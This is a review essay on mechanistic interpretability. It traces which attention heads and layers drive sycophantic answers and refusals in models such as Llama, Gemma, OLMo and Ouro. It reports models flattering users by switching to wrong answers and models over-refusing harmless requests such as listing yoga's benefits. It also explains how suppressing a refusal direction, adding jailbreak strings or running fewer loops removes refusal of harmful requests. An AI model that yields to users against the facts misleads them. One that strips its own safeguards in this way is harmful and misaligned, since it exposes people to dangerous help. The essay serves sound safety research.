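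An appeal doesn't need to contain the name, though. In another test, the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The success rate in Llama fell from 47% to 34%, but restoring head 24 in layer 17 still had a larger effect than restoring any other head. Restoring it closed 67% of the gap between the persuaded and control runs, so even in Llama a third of the change remained.

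### A small correction and its cost

If appeals work through a few heads, a small change to those heads should make a model harder to mislead. Without changing the model's weights, Sun and colleagues trained a correction that uses two features from each token to adjust the answer-selecting heads' attention scores. On held-out questions with appeals, Llama's accuracy rose from 53.70% to 75.13%. Gains ranged from 12.30 points in Gemma 3 to 41.27 points in OLMo 2. A correction trained on randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

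Corrections trained on two of the three kinds of appeal (logical, emotional and credibility-based) also improved accuracy on the third, by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

On clean prompts, the correction made 3.6% to 4.8% of previously correct answers wrong. This side effect was much larger in a second task, in which models choose the best of four web documents for a search query and one document may contain an injected instruction to choose it. There, the correction made the models choose the injected document 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no document contained an injection.

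Part of the reason may be that the same heads handle legitimate evidence. Sun and colleagues gave the models questions that became answerable only when a text was extended, so changing the answer was correct. Llama's head 24 in layer 17 again had the largest effect. Transplanting its output from the longer version of the text into the shorter one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases. Transplants of the two Qwen3 heads did so in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases, though they shifted the logits substantially toward that answer.

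Even "answer-selecting" may be too narrow. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined an answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. Their best guess is that the head helps the model repeat something from the context by finding what the model is about to mention. The head always copies what it attends to, but the way it picks the position is complex. A correction that looks harmless on multiple-choice questions could therefore affect other kinds of text.

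### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues started from a problem with patching. In the helium question, the user's remark moves the answer from (D), helium, to (B), hydrogen. If a patch from the run without the remark restores (D), it might have removed the remark's influence or only copied over the answer that run had already computed.

Their label-swapped control separates the two explanations. It contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the two options, so that helium is now (B). A model that follows the swap correctly changes its answer from (D) to (B), the same change of letter as in the case with an opinion. To make sure that the models were following the text of the options, the researchers kept only questions on which the models handled every such swap correctly.

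In Llama 3.1 8B, the patch begins to undo the opinion's effect at about layer 12. The same patch has almost no effect on the label-swapped run up to layer 16, but a large effect from layer 17. So between layers 12 and 16, the final token holds something that pushes the model towards the user's answer, although the model has not yet retrieved an answer. This report calls this stage registration, and output writing follows from layer 17.

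Sun and colleagues also found their answer-selecting head at layer 17, in Llama 3 8B, a closely related model with the same number of layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that attention at layer 17 had a large effect when several agents pressed Llama 3.1 to change its answer. Three groups using different prompts thus point to the same part of the network. In the other models Chen and colleagues tested, retrieval starts at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

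### The opinion heads

Patching individual heads revealed two groups. From layer 17 onwards, heads that mattered in the opinion run also tended to matter in the label-swapped run (a correlation of 0.85). These are the answer-selecting heads, which have the same function whether the answer is right or wrong. Up to layer 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

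Restoring the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads in Llama reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, on questions selected because the opinion had changed the answer. Ablation is a harsher test because it removes all of a head's functions, including those unrelated to opinions. Setting a single opinion head's output to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 points when a wrong opinion was present and lowered it by at most 6 points when there was no opinion. Ablating a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

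Opinion heads don't seem to carry the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took open trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and transplanted a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. If the output contained "hydrogen", for example, it should make "hydrogen" more likely even in a question about geography. Answer-selecting heads had this effect, but it was only about a fifth as large for opinion heads. This supports the suggestion that registration leaves mainly a reference to the user's choice, which later heads resolve by attending back to the prompt.

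Both groups of heads exist before a model is trained to act as an assistant. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the instruction-tuned version. The ten strongest late heads had nearly identical average effects in the two versions (0.117 and 0.118 on the normalised scale). The ten strongest early heads in the tuned version had an average effect of 0.116, but the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base version. Post-training seems to amplify the user's opinion but barely change how the model selects answers.

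### Other wordings, and "Are you sure?"

An opinion head found with lettered options might respond only to letters. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the search in three other formats. In the first, the model answered trivia questions in its own words. In the second, the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another. In the third, the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest element. In every format, eight of the ten strongest heads were also among the ten strongest in the original format. The third result is especially useful because a head that merely copied words shared by the opinion and the option would have failed there.

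The pattern does not hold when the user expresses doubt without naming an alternative, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user proposes an answer, and the correlation across heads fell to 0.27. Probes showed that several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback encode the model's original, correct answer. Restoring these heads' earlier outputs helps bring that answer back, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress it. This makes sense because the prompt contains no preferred option for the heads to attend to.

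*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also reports that heads linked to giving in to pushback attend mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement, and that steering these heads makes the model reverse its answers less often.

Two kinds of sycophancy that look alike in a model's output can therefore depend on partly different heads. The evidence for the second kind is weaker, because Gemma 2 gave in to bare doubt only 0.8% of the time, which left 12 usable examples, too few to analyse individual heads.

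### One question, two routes

Suppose the question is which element is named after the Sun, and the options are (A) oxygen, (B) hydrogen, (C) neon and (D) helium. The correct answer is (D).

Sun and colleagues describe a prompt in which the user argues, before the options appear, that the answer must be hydrogen because the Sun consists mostly of it. As the network processes the options, shallower heads attend to this argument and raise the routing feature on the hydrogen option relative to the helium option. The table uses invented values to show how the formula turns this increase into a new answer. It assumes that the first two factors multiply to 2 and ignores attention to the rest of the prompt.

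| Option | Routing feature without appeal | Share of attention | Routing feature with appeal | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D) helium | 2.0 | 85% | 1.5 | 12% |
| (B) hydrogen | 1.0 | 12% | 2.5 | 87% |
| (A) oxygen and (C) neon, each | 0 | 2% | 0 | 1% |

At layer 17, the answer-selecting head attends mostly to hydrogen and copies its code to the final token. Later layers turn this into a high probability for "B".

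Now suppose the user gives the options first and then adds, "I believe the answer is (B)", the order Chen and colleagues used in their two-turn format and in the comparison with the base model. The remark comes too late to change anything at the option tokens, so helium keeps its routing value of 2.0 and hydrogen keeps 1.0. Instead, from about layer 12, opinion heads read the remark and write a reference to the user's choice at the final token. From layer 17, the answer-selecting heads retrieve hydrogen.

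The rank-one formula cannot describe this second case. A change at the final token alters only the factor that all the options share, and a larger factor would increase helium's lead. If the opinion redirects the answer-selecting heads, their scores must include at least one more term, which matches the reference at the final token with the option it refers to:

score of position j ≈ (shared factor × routing feature at j) + (match between the reference and option j)

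If a match adds 4 to hydrogen's score and 0 to the others, hydrogen scores 6 and helium 4, so hydrogen receives 88% of the attention. Neither study tests this extension. Chen and colleagues show what the late heads write but do not patch the heads' attention patterns.

Some independent evidence supports a second term. In a task that involves repeating a name, Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose scores combine at least two separate matches. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, makes a related argument about ordinary questions. When the options come before the question, the model cannot mark the correct option while reading it, because the question has not yet appeared. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92% of one set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 99% in the usual order. Almost the same heads contributed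 most to the answer in both cases. These heads evidently do not always depend on a mark made in advance, although the post compares only their direct contributions and so might miss a difference in what determines where they attend.

The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they place the decisive change at different positions. When the argument comes before the options, much of the conflict occurs at the option tokens, and a probe at the final token might not detect it until layer 17. When the opinion comes after the options, the option tokens stay the same, and the opinion's influence on the answer first appears at the final token.

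### How early is "early"?

In these studies, "early" means before an answer is selected. Even layer 12 of 32, at a relative depth of about 0.4, is in the middle band, and the answer-selecting heads that Sun and colleagues identified range in relative depth from 0.53 in Llama to 0.67 in Qwen3. So this view is closer to the late-layer view than the word "early" suggests. The two views still disagree about whether the upper layers resolve the conflict or mainly carry out a choice made in earlier layers.

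Restoring one head's attention at layer 17 often brings back the correct answer, so in those cases the model had not irreversibly committed to an answer before that layer. The last layers also matter. In Llama, restoring a head in layer 30 raised the correct answer's probability by 12 points, and restoring one in layer 31 raised it by 11, though these heads may partly be passing on what layer 17 selected.

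### Small models and short answers

Both studies use questions with short, checkable answers. Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks. Chen and colleagues included free-form trivia but measured the model's preference at the first token of the answer, and excluded subjects that require several steps of calculation. A model that writes a long reply can return to the user's claim many times, and neither study shows which heads would matter in such replies.

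The evidence that only a few heads carry the opinion signal also comes mainly from Llama. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, Chen and colleagues found the signal spread over more heads. Restoring ten heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, while restoring four in Llama left 13.5%. Ablating the most effective single head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by 16 to 18 points in Mistral and Gemma, compared with 44 in Llama.

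The models in the two studies have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and larger models may have more backup heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* examined heads that respond to false statements in models of up to 72 billion parameters. At 70 billion, patching those heads still changed the outcome, but ablating them no longer had a decisive effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Chen and colleagues argue that those heads track truth more than opinion, so the result may not carry over. But Kamath and colleagues also found redundancy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they intervened on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating a name. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

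## The view that the decision is spread over many layers: evidence from refusal

Research on refusal started by tracing it to a single direction in activation space. Components in any layer can write along that direction and any later layer can read it, so the finding is compatible with a decision made at one layer or spread across twenty. The case for a spread-out decision comes from later work on which components write the refusal signal, and at what depth.

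### One direction, no particular layer

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. By comparing each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, they found one direction on which its refusals depend. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

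These experiments reveal little about which layers write the refusal signal. The suppression acted throughout the network, so it would have removed the signal whether one layer or thirty wrote it. The addition acted at one layer, which shows that later layers can turn the signal into a refusal, but not that the model normally writes the signal at that layer.

A smaller experiment on Qwen 1.8B examined how the refusal signal reaches the final prompt token. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the signal there normally attend to the user's instruction. Some nonsense strings make a model comply with a harmful request when added after it. With one such string in the prompt, these heads attended to the string instead, and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. The experiment covered only one string in one small model, but it suggests that refusal, like sycophancy,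 depends on where certain heads attend.

### Judging harm and refusing

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues left open which it was. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

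At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, so a harmful request that the model goes on to answer still lies closer to other harmful requests. At the final prompt token, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or answer, and that same request lies with the others it answers. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles.

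Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

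A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, the direction is at least partly involved in writing the output, and a measurement that tracks it could miss a decision made earlier.

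Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, also separate the two signals by lowering the refusal signal but leaving the harm signal high. A detector that uses the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful requests.

Although this work divides refusal by token position and not by layer, it may still imply an order of layers, because attention at any layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the final token gets its information about harm from the end of the instruction, the refusal must form at least one layer after the harm judgment. But the final token can also attend to the rest of the instruction, so the model might compute harmfulness at the final token instead. The clusters alone do not distinguish these two possibilities.

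### Sixty-seven heads in OLMo

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured which components produce the refusal signal in OLMo-3 7B, a 32-layer model from Ai2. It took the refusal direction at layer 16, at a formatting token just before the reply, and calculated how much each component adds along that direction. This works like logit attribution, with the refusal direction in place of a word's direction.

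The signal is spread over many heads. On a score of how specifically each head writes towards refusal, the strongest, head 23 in layer 16, accounts for 11.7% of the total. The top ten, which lie in layers 11 to 16, account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. One of the top ten writes against refusal. MLPs supply 38% of the signal, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo detected no effect from MLPs when other agents pressed Llama to change its answer.

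The result is better evidence that the decision is spread over many components than that it is spread over many layers. Eight of the ten heads are in layers 14 to 16. Reblitz-Richardson read the direction at layer 16, which excluded every component in the upper half of the network.

These scores also leave out indirect effects, such as any influence the head in layer 11 has on where the heads in layers 14 to 16 attend. A share of 11.7% therefore can't be compared with the 47-point rise that Sun and colleagues got by patching a single head in Llama.

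### Many contributors, one point of no return

The same study contains evidence that a decision can be settled at a fairly definite depth even when many parts of the model contribute to it. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as how to embezzle an employer's funds and how to handle them honestly. In Llama 3.1 8B, he patched content from the harmless request into the harmful one and measured the change in the refusal signal.

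| Layer patched | Change in refusal signal when harmful content is removed |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 |
| 12 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.20 |
| 16 | −0.014 (indistinguishable from zero) |

By layer 16, removing the harm no longer lowered Llama's refusal signal, though adding harm still raised it by 0.142. Judged by these interventions, Llama's refusal became fixed between layers 14 and 16, at a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.50. Yet many components also contribute to its refusal signal, with MLPs supplying 30% of it. In OLMo, removing the harm still lowered the signal at layer 16, so its refusal was not yet fixed there.

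These results measure an internal signal, not the reply itself, and the Llama figures for layer 16 come from 36 pairs of requests. They still help distinguish two ideas that are often merged under the word "spread", because the number of components that contribute to a decision does not determine how many layers it takes.

Those components also respond to different things in different models. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson patched progressively larger parts of the model's representation of moral content. The largest patch transferred 66% of the full effect on moral judgments but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The effect on refusal had stopped growing with much smaller patches, at about the level that a harm direction alone could produce. In Llama, refusal and judgment both responded to a broad range of moral content. The OLMo result rests on 42 pairs, and the model refused only about 17%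 of the most severe requests whose harm lies in their intent.

The two abilities also come from different phases of training. OLMo's representation of moral content is almost complete by the end of pretraining, and later training rotates it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so post-training creates most of it. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that most of the heads important for sycophancy were already in place before post-training.

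### Late heads in Llama and Qwen, earlier ones in Gemma

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, extended their analysis past the middle of the network. They compared refusing because a request is harmful with declining because the model cannot know the answer. They used 213 sets of four prompts, with the prompts in each set sharing a topic and format. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and two similar requests that the model should answer.

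For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues calculated the average shift in activations between the answerable prompt and the refused one. The two shifts point in similar directions, especially at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50, where their cosine similarity is between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. They separate sharply only in the final layers. The logit lens shows that, in those layers, the shared part of the shifts favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separates words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words about what is available or known. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first decides to refuse and then specifies the reason.

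Son and colleagues' analysis of attention heads complicates the first half of that account. They trained versions of three models to make both kinds of refusal and identified the five heads in each that contribute most to the shared direction. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, these heads are concentrated at a relative depth of 0.80 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, they lie between 0.12 and 0.60, or from about layer 5 to layer 25 of 42. That range is early to middle, although Son and colleagues describe it as middle and late.

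The shared direction can be clearest in the first half of the network even though the strongest contributors are near the end, because cosine similarity ignores length. Two small shifts at a relative depth of 0.3 can be nearly parallel long before either is large enough to produce a refusal, and late heads may supply most of the length. A peak in similarity therefore shows where the two kinds of refusal are most alike, not where the decision to refuse is made. Adding the direction at the peak layer raised refusal rates, but this shows only that later layers can use the signal.

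The late heads may not be making the decision either. If Llama 3 8B resembles Llama 3.1, its decision is complete by layer 16, and heads beyond a relative depth of 0.80 would be strengthening or wording the refusal. Son and colleagues showed that removing the top heads weakens the shared signal more than removing random heads does, but they did not report whether the model then stopped refusing.

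There is better support for the finding that the grounds for refusal separate in late layers, though growing vector lengths could partly explain how sharp the separation looks. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and the measure that shows the split does not normalize the shifts for length, so the same difference in angle would look larger near the end of the network. But changing the reference layer did not remove the pattern, and MLPs in roughly the last tenth of the network affected the two kinds of refusal differently, so vector length is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

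### Two kinds of refusal in one model

Gemma's wide range of contributing heads could mean that different requests take different routes to a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B with requests for dangerous content and requests for the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?"

At layer 20, the directions for these two categories are about 75 degrees apart. Khindkar and Povarova then weakened features associated with each category at three depths and had another language model rate the replies' compliance from 0 to 5.

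| Layer (relative depth) | Rise in compliance on dangerous requests | Rise in compliance on requests about the model's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.21) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 (0.48) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 31 (0.74) | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The component for dangerous content has almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 20. The component for requests about the model itself seems to act from layer 9 onwards, but the evidence is weak. At layer 20, the interval around its effect on compliance includes zero. At layer 9, formal refusals fell from 60% to 45%, a difference of three replies in a set of 20 prompts. Only three of the 42 layers were sampled, so the dangerous-content component could start to have a clear effect anywhere between layers 10 and 20.

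Layer 31 seems more related to the act of refusing. The features there that respond most to dangerous requests concern apologies and warnings, while those at layer 9 concern procedures and chemical reactions. Weakening the layer-31 features also changed how the model declined, from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings about the danger.

But a signal in the middle of the network can also shape the wording of a refusal without changing the decision. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction at layer 20 to requests about the model's instructions, the model usually still refused but switched to safety language. Words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions.

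They take the different depth profiles as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. But their result at layer 31 fits a shared mechanism at least as well. Weakening the features for dangerous content at that layer also raised compliance on requests about the model's instructions by 0.65. If two early detectors fed a common late stage, damage to that stage would affect both kinds of refusal.

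### Models that run the same layers several times

The models discussed so far run each layer once. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times, feeding its output back in, and the operator chooses the number of loops. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) used this choice to separate detecting harm from acting on it in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*.

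Most of the tests use Ouro, a family of models that repeat their whole stack of layers, normally for four loops. After one loop, a linear probe can already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it scores the harmful request higher 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% after four loops.

Refusal takes longer to develop. Azizi and colleagues measured it as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, this gap is 0.13 after one loop, 0.64 after two and 0.83 after four. They counted only fluent answers, so the one-loop result covers 98 of the 260 harmful prompts.

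To find out what was missing, they calculated the refusal direction after each loop. After one loop, its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction is 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The information about harm is present, but much of it does not yet lie along the direction that the output depends on. The mismatch is only partial, since the final direction alone still ranks the one-loop activations correctly 88% to 97% of the time.

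Azizi and colleagues suggest that refusal survives better in models where the direction settles sooner. The largest model fits this pattern, with the highest similarity and the most refusal left after one loop, but the two smaller ones don't. Ouro-1.4B has the lowest similarity, yet it keeps more of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

Adding the refusal direction after one loop gives stronger evidence, though only in one model. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, it raised the refusal gap from −0.17 to 0.22, while a random direction raised it only to −0.05. In the other two models, it increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, so the later loops in those models add more than a shift along one fixed direction.

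Each loop of Ouro is a complete pass through its layers, so the result also does not show that an ordinary model detects harm in its early layers and forms a refusal in its late ones. Removing layers from ordinary models even produced the opposite order of loss. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3 1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its score on school maths problems.

Training can change how much depth a refusal needs. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B further safety training in two ways, using the same data. The refusal gap at one loop averaged 0.07 over three runs when the training signal came only from the last loop, and 0.43 when it came from a randomly chosen loop for each example. Refusal seems to form late in these models partly because ordinary safety training never requires it to form sooner.

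### Stages, backups or a sum

"Spread over many layers" could describe a chain of stages, each needing the one before it, so that breaking any stage would prevent a refusal. It could also describe a set of backups, each able to produce a refusal, so that breaking one would change little.

A third possibility is that many components each add a little to one signal, and the model refuses when the total is high enough. Suppose it refuses above a total of 6, and 20 components add 0.5 each. Removing any one leaves 9.5, so the model still refuses and each component looks unnecessary. Removing nine leaves 5.5, and the refusal disappears. None of these components is a backup, because none does more when another is missing, but the two cases are easy to confuse.

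There is fairly good evidence that refusal happens in stages. Models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so detection and refusal are separate steps. In Llama, changing the content of the request stops affecting whether the model refuses well before the layers where the grounds for refusing diverge. Kompella and Mahajan likewise place the decision in Sarvam-30B before the layers that turn it into output.

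The evidence that refusal has backup components is weaker. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each category has its own direction, and suppressing directions leaves other refusal components in place. But steering along any of them produces a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, while other features shape the style of each category. Components for different categories need not be backups for one another, since each may handle requests that the others would miss.

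Reblitz-Richardson found signs of what may be redundancy in Llama. Suppressing one direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests only from 90% to 47.5%, while the same kind of intervention eliminated refusals in OLMo and Qwen2.5. The difference could mean that Llama has backup mechanisms for refusal, or that its refusals already depend partly on other directions. For sycophancy and false statements, the evidence of redundancy is clearest in models with about 70 billion parameters, which are many times larger than most models in the 2026 refusal studies.

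In another test, he removed the refusal direction from OLMo's activations at layer 16 alone, and the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly answered 17. Removing random directions changed the outcome for none of them. This result fits neither a simple chain, where removing a necessary signal should have reduced refusals, nor a simple set of backups, where a full backup in later layers should have kept the replies the same.

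OLMo's 67 heads could be adding their effects together, or some could be backups for others. Attribution can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures what each head contributes when all the others are working. A researcher would have to remove some heads and check whether the rest contribute more, similar to the test Kamath and colleagues ran for name repetition.

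## Why different measurements give different depths for the same decision

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the logit lens and Chen and colleagues on patching, while much of the work on refusal relied mainly on attribution. Nobody knows the true sequence of events in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether different results reflect a real disagreement or only a difference in method. The effect of the method is easy to see in a made-up network, where the sequence is known.

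### A ten-layer example

Suppose a ten-layer network answers a question with and without a user's remark favouring a wrong answer, U. Only layers 3, 6 and 9 matter. Layer 3 attends to the remark and writes a flag at the final prompt token that means "user prefers U". The flag has no component along any word's output direction, so it does not directly change the logits. Layer 6 reads the flag and sets the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of U to +4 if the flag is absent and −2 if it is present. Layer 9 doubles this difference by adding a second copy.

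final difference without the remark = 0 + 4 + 4 = +8

final difference with the remark = 0 − 2 − 2 = −4

The network therefore answers correctly without the remark and picks U with it.

Now suppose a researcher copies the whole running vector at the final prompt token from the run without the remark into the run with it. After layer 2 the flag does not exist yet. Layer 3 then reads the remark, which is still in the prompt, and the difference ends at −4 as before:

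effect of patching after layer 2 = (−4 − (−4)) / (8 − (−4)) = 0

After layer 3, the patch removes the flag. Layer 6 writes +4 and layer 9 doubles it:

effect of patching after layer 3 = (8 − (−4)) / (8 − (−4)) = 1

The table adds the lens readings and a narrower intervention, which removes the flag and leaves the rest of the vector alone.

| After layer | Lens, no remark | Lens, with remark | Effect of patching the whole vector | Effect of removing only the flag |
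|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–8 | +4 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9–10 | +8 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

Patching first works at layer 3, the lens readings diverge at layer 6, and the gap between those readings is largest from layer 9 onward. These layers are at relative depths of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so a researcher could call the same decision early, middle or late. Only the last column shows that the decision is fixed at layer 6, because removing the flag after that layer has no effect.

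Attribution gives another result. Layers 6 and 9 each contribute 6 to the final gap of 12 between the two runs. Layer 3 contributes nothing, although the runs would not differ without it. Patching the output of layer 9 alone changes the final difference to −2 + 4 = +2, an effect of 0.5, and restores the correct answer. Layer 9 only amplifies the signal in its input, but both measurements make it appear responsible for half the decision.

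Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for cases like this. In path patching, the patched component can influence only one chosen later component. Here, patching layer 3 would have no effect along its direct path to the output and full effect along the path through layer 6.

### What the logit lens misses

The lens can't show the flag because it treats every vector as if it were ready for the output layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the method's critical limitation. It adds that the method shows only correlation, because it doesn't test what effect the decoded words have in the model.

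In real models the mismatch is large. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction the lens uses for a word with the direction that actually raises the word's logit through the remaining layers. After layer 16 of 32 in OLMo-3 7B, the two were 75 degrees apart, where 90 would mean unrelated. The lens's top word matched the model's own at half or more of the positions only from layer 30, and in SmolLM3 3B only from layer 35 of 36. These figures come from encyclopedia text and the full vocabulary. Choosing among four letters is an easier test, so the lens curves for sycophancy are probably more reliable, but I would not put much weight on a flat stretch in the first half of one.

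Two medical studies found causal effects at shallower layers than those where the lens can read the model's answer. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), audio models judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. The lens reading becomes as accurate as the model's answer only at about two thirds of the depth, but 77% to 92% of the neurons selected for their causal influence lie before that point. *ModaLens* (2026) studies a model that receives a medical image and a written report. The lens did not track the model's answer until layer 46 of 62. Blocking the report's influence restored the model's sensitivity to the image when the block began in shallow layers, but not when it began in deep ones.

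The tuned lens is the usual remedy, but its results are mixed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that it raised next-word accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the first four layers of a 12-layer model, while *ModaLens* found that it did worse than the plain lens.

Lens readings also depend on which target tokens are counted. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) compared readings on maths problems and encyclopedia text. In the last third of Qwen2.5 7B's layers, the difference between the two kinds of text was 0.133 over all target tokens and 0.192 over content tokens alone, so part of what looks like a property of late layers depends on the choice of tokens.

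Gu and colleagues propose reading a state through the model's remaining layers, with a limit on how many more times information can move between positions. With one such move allowed, the reading matched the model's top word in 86% of cases averaged over all layers, against 15% for the plain lens in OLMo-3 and 4% in SmolLM3. But a more faithful reading still doesn't establish at which layer the model decides. In the ten-layer network, a reading that allows no further moves would show U from layer 3, where the flag appears. With one move allowed, it would show U from the start, because layer 3 could still fetch the remark. With no limit, the reading equals the final answer at every layer of any model.

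### What a probe picks up

A probe trained on the tokens of the remark could tell the two runs apart before layer 1, because the words differ. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, a probe for the agent's behaviour scored well above chance at layer 0, because the prompt's content is already readable there. But the direction the probe found changed the behaviour only when the researchers intervened at later layers. A baseline that predicts the behaviour from the prompt's features alone helps show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the prompt's content.

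A probe can also find real information that the network doesn't use until later layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 28 dialogues in which two speakers plan a research project. Each speaker's expertise, from school student to professor, shows only in how they write. A probe identified the partner's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, but its accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. They then added the difference between two levels of expertise to the activations and measured how far a readout at the last layer moved. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

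The paper's conclusion that the early representation is causally inert is stronger than the experiment supports. The activations come from the position just before the reply, and the dialogue stays in the prompt, so later layers could extract the partner's expertise from it again and overwrite the change. The readout is also weak because it is a probe for the same attribute that probes can barely detect in the second half of the network. Still, the gap between layers 8 and 36 shows that peak accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

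Probes can also perform poorly at layers that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, object tokens in the middle layers affect the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from those tokens accurately, but the tokens no longer affect the answer.

### Patches that come too late or too early

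Wang and colleagues' patch at Llama's last layer was bound to carry the answer over. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component patched in layer N already reflects clean versions of everything in the layers below. Okamoto and Sarti got a value of 1.01 when they patched and read at the same layer, and they rightly treat it as a calibration, not a finding.

Patching an early layer may have no effect only because later layers can read the same information from its source. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for one-word answers but banned the obvious word, for example asking for the capital of France without using "Paris". In the lens readings, runs that obeyed the ban diverged from runs that broke it at layers 22 to 27, the last six of 28. Rana also copied the final-token state from a run without the ban into a run with it. Doing this at layers 0 to 17 changed the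 forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Rana notes that this doesn't show that those layers ignore the ban, since later layers can still read it from other positions.

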